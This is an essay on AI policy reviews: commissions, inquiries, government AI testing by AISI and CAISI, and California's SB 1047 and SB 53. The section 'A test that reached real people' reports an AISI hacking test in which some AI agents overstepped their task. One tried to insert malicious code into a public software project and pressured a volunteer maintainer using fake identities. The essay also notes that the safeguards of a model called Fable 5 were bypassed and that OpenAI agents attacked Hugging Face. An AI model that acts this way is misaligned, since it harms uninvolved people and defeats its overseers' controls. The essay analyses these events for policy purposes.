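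The best-known example is the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Its members were five Republicans and five Democrats who had held high office. The commission found that intelligence agencies had missed the plot because they failed to share information. In July 2004 it unanimously proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee them. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the change at first, but the public strongly supported it. Congress created the post the same year the commission proposed it.

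The idea was more than 30 years old by then. The commissioners added political credibility, which Tama believes usually matters more than technical expertise. If he is right, a commission on AI would need senior politicians from both parties at least as much as it needed computer scientists.

Members of Congress had already investigated the attacks themselves. Tama explained in an article for Good Authority that they split along party lines over who was to blame and could not agree on remedies. Both investigations followed the same disaster, so the disaster alone can't explain why only the second led to a major law. The comparison isn't perfect, because the commissioners also campaigned for their proposals long after their work had officially ended.

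Commissions agree surprisingly often. More than two-thirds of the national security panels that Tama studied reported unanimously. Members spend dozens of hours together in private, and they know a divided report will carry less weight. Retired politicians also have little to gain from a public quarrel, unlike sitting legislators, who can win publicity from one.

A report can also be useful later, even if it is ignored at first. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the commission's main proposal into a bill, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with about 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that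 the department would not exist without the commission.

The Hart–Rudman report gave legislators a plan when they wanted one, but it did not prevent the September 11 attacks. A similar report on AI could help after a serious but limited incident, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week. It would help little if people could not recover from the first disaster.

### What happened after 51 commissions

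Tama tested his theory on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To measure their impact, he checked whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of his book with his reply, describes these methods.

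The median rating was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. According to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, the government adopted on average about half of the recommendations of commissions that the executive branch appointed after a crisis, compared with about 31% where there had been no crisis.

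Tama expected commissions to have more influence if they followed a crisis, which he defined as a disaster or a government scandal. He expected the same of commissions appointed by the executive branch, because it can act before public attention moves on and tends to choose less divided members. He also thought a narrow mandate would make it easier for members to agree. Tama (2011) reports in the book's last chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, that statistical tests supported all three hypotheses. But these tendencies have large exceptions. The 9/11 Commission got the highest rating even though Congress had created it and given it a broad mandate.

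A government under pressure might have changed something even without a commission, which could also explain the result about crises. Tama used case studies to look for reforms that depended on the commission. In early 2004, with an election coming, Bush appointed the Robb–Silberman Commission after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tama concluded that Bush mainly wanted to defuse the criticism. Even so, the commissioners proposed 74 reforms, and Bush told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each one. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed. The White House had not considered such a large reorganisation before it read the report, and a Justice Department official said that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission."

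This is stronger evidence than the averages, although officials can misjudge what would have happened otherwise. The ratings are less reliable. Loch Johnson, whose review is in the collection by Holsti and colleagues, had worked for the Aspin–Brown Commission, which studied the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996. He objected that it scored 2.78 while a later commission on terrorism scored 3.08, even though the government adopted none of the later one's main recommendations within 18 months. Some commissions had only two ratings and half had six or fewer, so a gap of 0.3 means very little. Tama replied that officials' ratings reflect quiet changes inside agencies that outsiders can't see. That is plausible, but some of the people he asked were rating their own work.

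Tama also counted a reform as a success once the government had adopted it, whether or not officials later made it work. The political scientist Amy Zegart asked whether governments had carried out the recommendations of intelligence commissions in the 1990s, and found that they mostly hadn't. Tama attributes the disagreement partly to Zegart's stricter standard and partly to the period, which had no major intelligence crisis. Zegart's standard is better for judging whether a law made anyone safer.

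### A six-month commission on AI

In October 2026 Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, asked Congress to create a commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Zoë Baird had previously advised the US commerce secretary on technology. She wanted the members to include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

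1. What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it lack?
2. What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop and use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Congress set up an AI commission once before, from 2018 to 2021, to study national security. Baird's proposed commission would go straight to regulation. She argues that when the people building a technology warn that it could be catastrophic, the debate over whether government must act should be over. In the 1970s, an Australian government similarly told a commission on Aboriginal land rights to work out how to recognise those rights rather than whether to. Australia's House of Representatives passed two bills based on its recommendations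 in 1975, according to ANZSOG's *Royal commissions and policy influence* (2020). But the government had already announced that it would restore land rights, and neither Congress nor the White House has made a comparable decision about AI.

Baird says Congress should immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review, without waiting for the commission, which would also consider emergency measures. Interim measures like these make a slow study much less dangerous, but Congress would probably have to pass them, and Baird herself calls Congress unprepared. If Congress could quickly agree to put reviewers inside companies, it would have less need of a commission to help it agree.

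Baird's two precedents support the proposal only in part. As she says, the Aspin–Brown Commission urged the intelligence agencies to focus on new threats such as terrorism several years before most Americans took them seriously. But its rating was below the median, and Harold Brown, who led it, told Tama that its members "didn't make a big push" for their proposals. The 9/11 Commission led to a law, but it reported almost three years after the attacks. The plan produced in six months came from a private task force convened in 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran. She says agencies began using the task force's ideas at once, and that the 9/11 Commission took another 20 months to absorb them.

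An AI commission could easily take longer than six months. Mark Montgomery, who directed a US commission on cybersecurity, told FDD that many commissions take 12 to 18 months to set up, when they should take two. Even if Congress had created Baird's commission on the day her article appeared, its first report would not have been due until late April 2027.

Her plan also lacks two of the conditions Tama found helpful, because Congress would appoint the commission and its mandate would be very broad. It is unclear whether there has been a crisis in his sense. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the damage was far less than in September 2001, and a company was at fault rather than the government. Legislators may feel enough pressure to appoint a commission but not enough to adopt its proposals.

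### The cybersecurity commission

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Montgomery directed, did well without any of these conditions. Congress created it in a 2018 law, with a broad mandate and no particular disaster to respond to. It reported in March 2020, and within two years Congress and the executive branch had fully or partly carried out 58% of its 82 recommendations.

According to FDD, the commissioners wrote their recommendations with legislation in mind. They turned 54 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft bills, so that legislators did not have to find someone to write them. Several commissioners were members of Congress who sat on the relevant committees, and they put many of the drafts into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Congress enacted 22 of the commission's provisions about nine months after the report. FDD has an interest in presenting the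 commission as a success, since it houses the project that continues the commission's work, but the provisions are a matter of public record.

An AI commission could also draft bills and use the defence bill to pass them, but the political conditions would be harder to reproduce. Cybersecurity was not a partisan subject, and the staff recalled that members arrived without firm ideas about the answer. Many members of Congress already have a position on AI regulation. Lobbyists were also less active in 2020 because of the pandemic, and AI companies are unlikely to lobby so little.

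### A budget plan that fell three votes short

Sitting legislators can also cause a commission to fail. In 2010 President Obama appointed the Simpson–Bowles Commission to find a way to control the national debt. Its chairs, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed higher taxes, spending cuts, including on health care, and changes to Social Security, the public pension system. They projected that this would hold the debt at 60% of national income by 2023.

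Obama's order required 14 of the 18 members to approve the plan before it went to Congress, and only 11 did. Twelve of the members were sitting legislators. One of them, Paul Ryan, who would soon chair the House Budget Committee, voted against the plan, and the White House never gave it much support, according to Brookings' *When and why does Congress create fiscal commissions?*. Congress later enacted parts of the plan but not the overall bargain.

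Alan Greenspan's commission had succeeded with a similar problem in the early 1980s, when Social Security was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. Its members also failed to agree at first, but a smaller group of them then negotiated privately, often with White House officials, and Congress based its 1983 reforms on the result. Everyone involved could see when the money would run out. The debt in 2010 was a serious problem but had no such deadline, so a painful compromise was easier to reject.

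Tama added in The Wilson Quarterly that higher taxes and lower benefits affect most Americans directly, while reforms of security agencies usually don't. AI rules may fall in between, since a duty to test models would immediately affect the companies that had to comply, but few voters would notice it. There is also no agreed date by which AI becomes dangerous, so legislators on an AI commission would be just as free to put off a decision.

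In 2011, Congress appointed a committee of 12 legislators to reduce the deficit, with $1.2 trillion of spending cuts to begin automatically if they failed to agree by a deadline. They failed, and the cuts began. An automatic trigger like this can force a government to act even when its advisers can't agree, but only by carrying out the policy already written into the trigger.

### How many recommendations governments carry out

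The main objection to this view is that governments ignore most of what reviewers recommend. British inquiries provide some of the best evidence for it. In *Public inquiries*, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, cite a count by lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. The lawyers found that governments and other bodies had adopted 302 of the more than 1,400 recommendations made by 29 inquiries since 1994. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, explains that this count covered inquiries into health care, so it may not apply to other subjects.

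The table compares it with three other cases. Australia's state of Victoria set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, after deadly bushfires in 2009. The UK government (2026) reported its progress on the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. The Solarium figures come from FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025). The numbers of recommendations are approximate because that report gives percentages.

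| Review | What counts as success | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 UK health care inquiries since 1994 | Adopted | 302 of more than 1,400 | Under 22% |
| Grenfell Tower inquiry, February 2026 | Completed | 12 of 61 | 20% |
| Solarium Commission, 2024 | Fully implemented | About 39 of 82 | 48% |
| Solarium Commission, 2025 | Fully implemented | About 29 of 82 | 35% |
| Victorian bushfires commission | Accepted | 66 of 67 | 99% |

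These figures measure different things. Victoria's 99% is only the share of recommendations that its government accepted. The Grenfell figure is low partly because it is early. Officials were still working on the other 49 recommendations and expected to close 70% of the total by the end of 2026. FDD counts a recommendation as implemented once there is a law, an executive order or other definitive action, but a recommendation can later lose that status. The number of implemented Solarium recommendations fell by about ten in a year, which FDD blames partly on cuts to staff and budgets. Two weeks before it published the 35% figure, FDD wrote in its memo that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented", probably counting those that were only partly done.

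### Why a count can mislead

Even a careful count gives every recommendation equal weight. Suppose a panel on AI makes 20 recommendations, of which 15 are for agencies to train staff or publish guidance and five would create legal duties for developers. If the government carries out 13 of the first group and none of the second, its follow-through is 65%, almost twice the Solarium Commission's, but no developer would have to do anything differently. Minor recommendations are usually cheap and have few opponents, so governments will tend to carry them out first. ANZSOG notes that many of the Victorian commission's recommendations would streamline or improve existing policies, which made them relatively easy to implement.

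A central recommendation may also count as adopted even if legislators weakened it. The 9/11 Commission wanted a director of national intelligence with control over budgets and staff. Congress created the post but removed much of that control after the Defense Department complained. Tama acknowledges that this weakened the post, but he thinks the director still improved cooperation between the agencies.

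A few neglected recommendations can matter more than all the others. McKee and colleagues cite a House of Lords report which concluded that hospital deaths in Mid Staffordshire might have been avoided if the health service had followed the recommendations of a 2001 inquiry into deaths in Bristol. The report also concluded that the Grenfell fire might have been prevented if the authorities had dealt with the findings of a 2013 inquest into an earlier tower block fire.

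A low count of adopted recommendations can be misleading too. Governments may have good reasons to reject a proposal, such as its cost, and one major reform can justify a report even if its other recommendations are not adopted. In the 1970s, Wolanin studied 99 American commissions and asked instead whether the government had acted on at least one important recommendation from each. It had in roughly half of the cases. For AI reviews, the most useful method would be to track only the recommendations that would bind developers, and to list them when the report is published, before anyone knows which ones the government will adopt.

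### Why recommendations fail

Follow-through is poor in Britain, as in the United States, partly because governments usually have no duty to respond to recommendations. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed that the government reply within three months, and the government said six was more realistic. Ireton accepts that recommendations aren't binding, but she wants governments to explain any refusal.

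Reviewers also make their own advice hard to follow. If they write that "the Government should consider" something, every department can assume that another one will do it. Ireton advises them to name the responsible body and tie each proposal to a specific finding. Drawing on research by Alastair Stark and Sophie Yates, she suggests consulting widely while writing recommendations but making only a few organisations responsible for carrying them out. A panel would do better to tell a particular agency to write a containment standard by a particular date than to tell "the AI industry" to improve containment.

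Long lists of recommendations may be another problem. According to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded*, 54 British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, or about 59 each. Ireton believes short, focused lists do better, but Tama found no clear evidence of this in his American data. He thinks a commission can make many proposals if it draws attention to a few of them, because journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful.

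Slow inquiries are also less likely to lead to change. The Grenfell inquiry took seven years, during which Britain had five prime ministers and seven heads of the department responsible for the inquiry. The politicians who receive a report after that long did not commission it and may not care about it. The Bichard Inquiry, which followed the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham, took only eight months in 2004, made 31 recommendations and led to major changes in criminal-record checks. McKee and colleagues call it one of the most effective inquiries Britain has held.

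Some reviewers have tried to stay involved after reporting. The chair of Britain's infected blood inquiry kept it open after the final report to monitor the government's response. *Public inquiries*, a paper by Williams (2026) for the Nuffield Foundation, proposes a permanent Council of Inquiries that would check what governments do with recommendations and report to Parliament. The proposal may be hard to get adopted. Parliamentary committees, a human rights group and the Institute for Government have all studied the inquiry system since 2014, and Williams finds that none of their reports led the government to coordinate a reform, although ministers agreed that change was needed.

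## The case that government testing is itself a safeguard

Government testers can sometimes make an AI model safer without waiting for a legislature to adopt their advice. If a developer gives them access to a model before release and they find a way to make it do something dangerous, the developer can fix the weakness or postpone the launch. This can happen much faster than a public inquiry, since even a quick one takes months to report. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that testers at the US Commerce Department's AI centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

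OpenAI chose to make that repair, though, and it presumably took little effort. It is less clear whether a developer would make a repair that delayed a major launch. Testing also protects nobody if the testers lack the access or skill to find the flaw.

### The British institute and the American centre

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, developers let the institute switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Testers can then see what a criminal who got past those filters could do with the model.

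The Biden administration set up a similar body, the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. Under its first director it reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reports. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) notes that its new mandate put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI's staff were also to help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

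The technical work continued under each name. By the time CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The centre listed "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, and testing works as a safeguard through such improvements.

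The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller than the British institute, AISI, although most of the leading developers are American. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer included a temporary loan that raised CAISI's funds for the year from $10 million to about $15 million. Both imply that AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

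This difference may affect what the testers find. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how it was tested. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some in confidence. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed one in April 2026 after four days, and his successor resigned within months.

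### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in this sequence:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
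2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

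The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. The investor David Sacks, who had lobbied against those drafts, called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying releases. If he is right, the framework will burden developers little, but testers who find a serious flaw near the end of the 30 days will have to rely on the company to postpone its launch.

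Officials finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. This exemption is odd because a developer can still add a filter to a closed model after release but can't recall weights people have already copied. Testing before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability.

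### How the government forced two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none found a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests.

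On the afternoon of 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. AISI's testers had also found a weakness, but SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was Amazon's findings that alarmed the Commerce Department, and that Amazon's chief executive had called the treasury secretary about them. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

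Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious weaknesses quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to these commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), and Fable returned the next day.

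The finding led to a fix in less than three weeks. It's less clear that the fix made people much safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that the new filter blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with access to those other models could check the comparison.

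The episode is also poor evidence for government testing in particular. A company found the weakness that mattered, and the government's own testers seem to have had little influence over the response. According to Transformer, CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The threat of keeping the models offline probably sped up the repair more than any test did.

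### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed the model to the government first and, at the government's request, limited the launch on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch.

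Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The table compares the June order and the two cases with what one would expect from a licensing law.

| Feature of a licensing law | The order of 2 June | What happened in June and July |
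|---|---|---|
| Developers need permission to release | Expressly ruled out | OpenAI held back its broad launch until officials agreed |
| A public standard | A classified threshold | No published standard in either case |
| A time limit | Up to 30 days of access | 19 days offline for Anthropic; a 12-day preview for OpenAI |
| A penalty for going ahead | None | Export controls on Anthropic, after release |
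| A right to challenge the decision | No new rights that a court could enforce | Anthropic objected publicly but complied |

Industry executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a problem afterwards. So although a developer may still legally decline to take part, and the framework probably covers only a few companies, the arrangement works much like a licence for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a company can't know in advance what it has to do. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

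Many critics accept that governments should be able to stop a release. Anthropic itself said the government should have this power, under a statutory process with clear rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, considers review before release reasonable in principle but objects to the secrecy. She points out that encryption export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish which hacking abilities make a model subject to review without publishing the tests.

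### Testing by consent

Export controls are an unusual tool, and the testers have no authority over them. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand a model or stop its release. A House of Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. If AISI found a dangerous flaw and the developer considered the risk acceptable, AISI could only try to persuade the developer otherwise.

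Consent also affects which models the testers see and when. Companies use their strongest models internally before offering them to anyone else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own test environments. A government test in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

The case for voluntary testing is strongest when a developer would lose more from an undiscovered flaw than from a delay. A company that sells to banks has good reason to fix a flaw before a customer finds it. Unless it expects to be held liable, it has less reason to spend money on a danger that would mostly affect strangers, such as someone using its model to attack a water supply.

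### Unpublished results and political control

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*. They also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally but was still not publishing in November.

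A detailed account of a flaw could help an attacker, so there are good reasons to keep some results secret, but testers can tell the developer privately and publish a summary after the repair. Without a summary, other developers can't check their own models for the same weakness, and legislators can't find out whether companies fix what the testers report. The problem predates the current administration. In October 2024, NIST helped run an exercise that found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, and the results were never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites a former NIST employee who said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

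The White House has since moved to oversee the centre more directly. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the change could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

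Both could be right. In June, officials made their decisions about Anthropic with little regard for CAISI's tests, so the centre's staff might have more influence if they worked closer to those officials. But the officials also want American companies to win a race, which gives them a reason to prefer reassuring results. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if it did.

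### A test that reached real people

AISI publishes more than its American counterpart, including an account of its own worst failure. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

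AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. It had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider it soon enough. An error in some tasks made it look impossible to succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without the error. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July, but staff learned of it only on 28 July, from a general security alert. They then shut everything down within an hour.

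At first it was unclear whether the agent had identified its targets as real. AISI later replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

AISI said this was exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That is only partly convincing, because the exercise was meant to compare two simulated networks, and the institute learned about the behaviour by exposing members of the public to it. AISI also said that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome. Government testers work with stronger models and weaker safeguards than the public does, so a badly contained test can create a danger that ordinary use of the same model would not.

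Still, the test revealed a real problem, and AISI explained its mistakes in enough detail for other laboratories to avoid them. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. CAISI also tests models without their usual safeguards. If it had a similar accident and its results remained unpublished, other testers might not learn from the accident.

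### Whether testers should also be regulators

Some supporters of government testing see the testers' lack of legal power as an advantage. In March 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the United States should keep its institute in a "nonregulatory role" and fund it better. A company can give such a body access to a model without safeguards and let the company's engineers speak freely about their worries. If the same officials could fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to approve every answer.

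The developers' behaviour gives this argument some support. They have handed over models with the safeguards removed, and OpenAI has asked the government to give the American centre more money and responsibility. But a company might also favour an inspector because the inspector cannot punish anyone. Anthropic, though, offered the government more access after the export controls. Its best models were offline at the time, so the offer may be weak evidence of how companies would treat a permanent regulator.

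Testers can also have a legal right to information without becoming regulators. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can legally compel airlines to hand over evidence, but a different agency writes the safety rules and issues fines. The Commons committee proposed a similar division for AI, with a separate regulator to enforce the rules and AISI to supply technical evidence. Developers would probably be more guarded with AISI's staff if they knew a regulator might see the results, but they could no longer refuse to have their models tested.

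## California: from expert report to statute

The four views of commissioned reviews differ on whether recommendations become legal duties, whether the government would have acted sooner without the review, and whether the evidence arrives in time to affect the decision. People who see reviews as preparation for law expect the recommendations to become duties, while those who see them as postponement think the government would otherwise have acted sooner. The case for studying a risk before acting fails if the evidence comes too late.

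Events in California are relevant to all three questions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, asked experts for advice, and a year later signed a weaker bill by the same senator. In 2026 he asked for advice again, this time about measures that included some from the vetoed bill.

### The veto and the working group

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a very large model and to be able to shut the model down completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would also have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm. Outside auditors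 would have checked the developers' work.

The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 to 9 in August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Chamber of Commerce and several of the largest AI developers opposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic uses. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science". On the same day he announced a group of experts who would help provide that evidence.

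The group's leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments from outside experts and published its final report on 17 June, eight and a half months after the veto.

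Bommasani and colleagues' report set out eight principles but did not argue for or against any bill. The group was mainly concerned that outsiders knew too little about AI companies. In an index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, companies would use their own expertise to manage risks, but they would have to disclose what they were doing, and independent experts would check it.

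Independent checks were difficult because many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research. Someone who found a flaw could lose access to the model or be sued. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who test models in good faith. They also favoured a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those governments run for aircraft and vaccines.

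The final report says that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft. But it still leaves out one of SB 1047's most disputed requirements, a mandatory way to shut models down in an emergency. Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, told TIME that the report "steers clear" of this requirement.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

Wiener had introduced another bill, SB 53, in January 2025. When the final report appeared, it was still a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and he was considering which of the report's recommendations to add, according to a CalMatters article in Pasadena Now. In July he rewrote the bill to include the report's findings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to go ahead.

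The bill that summer was stronger than the eventual law. It required an independent audit every year, according to LegiPlex, and an analysis for the California Assembly (2025) shows that it protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. The law left out both the audit and the protection for contractors. The bill had changed to address its opponents' concerns, according to another analysis for the Assembly that September. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

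The table compares the main provisions. It shows the grade of safeguard that each of the working group's recommendations would have if legislators made it compulsory.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group (advice) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write a protocol before training and submit plans to the attorney general: duty to test or contain | Publish safety and security practices: duty to disclose | Publish a safety framework and follow it: duty to disclose |
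| Outside checks | Undergo independent audits: duty to test or contain | Allow independent evaluation: duty to test or contain | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down completely: duty to test or contain | None | None |
| Incidents | Report safety incidents to the state: duty to disclose | Report harmful incidents: duty to disclose | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent: duty to disclose |

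SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure by legally requiring a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. But the developer decides what to commit to, and a vague framework is easy to follow.

*California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (Ramirez, 2025) lists four main requests from the group's draft: disclosure of risks, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and work on a system for reporting dangerous models. SB 53 met three of the four within a year, which was fast and unusually complete by the standards of British or American commissions. But the legislators left out independent evaluation, which was essential to the group's plan to verify what companies said.

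### What the detour cost, and what it gained

California laws normally take effect on the first of January after the governor signs them. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of it would have applied from January 2025, a year before SB 53. In December 2026, California still did not require the audits or shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

The veto caused this delay, though, and the review may not have added to it. Overriding Newsom required two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, and SB 1047 had fallen short of that. Legislators could have sent him a weaker bill in 2025 without waiting for the experts, but it would probably have reached him no earlier than SB 53 did. Without the report, a disclosure law would therefore most likely have been enacted at about the same time, unless Newsom had vetoed it too.

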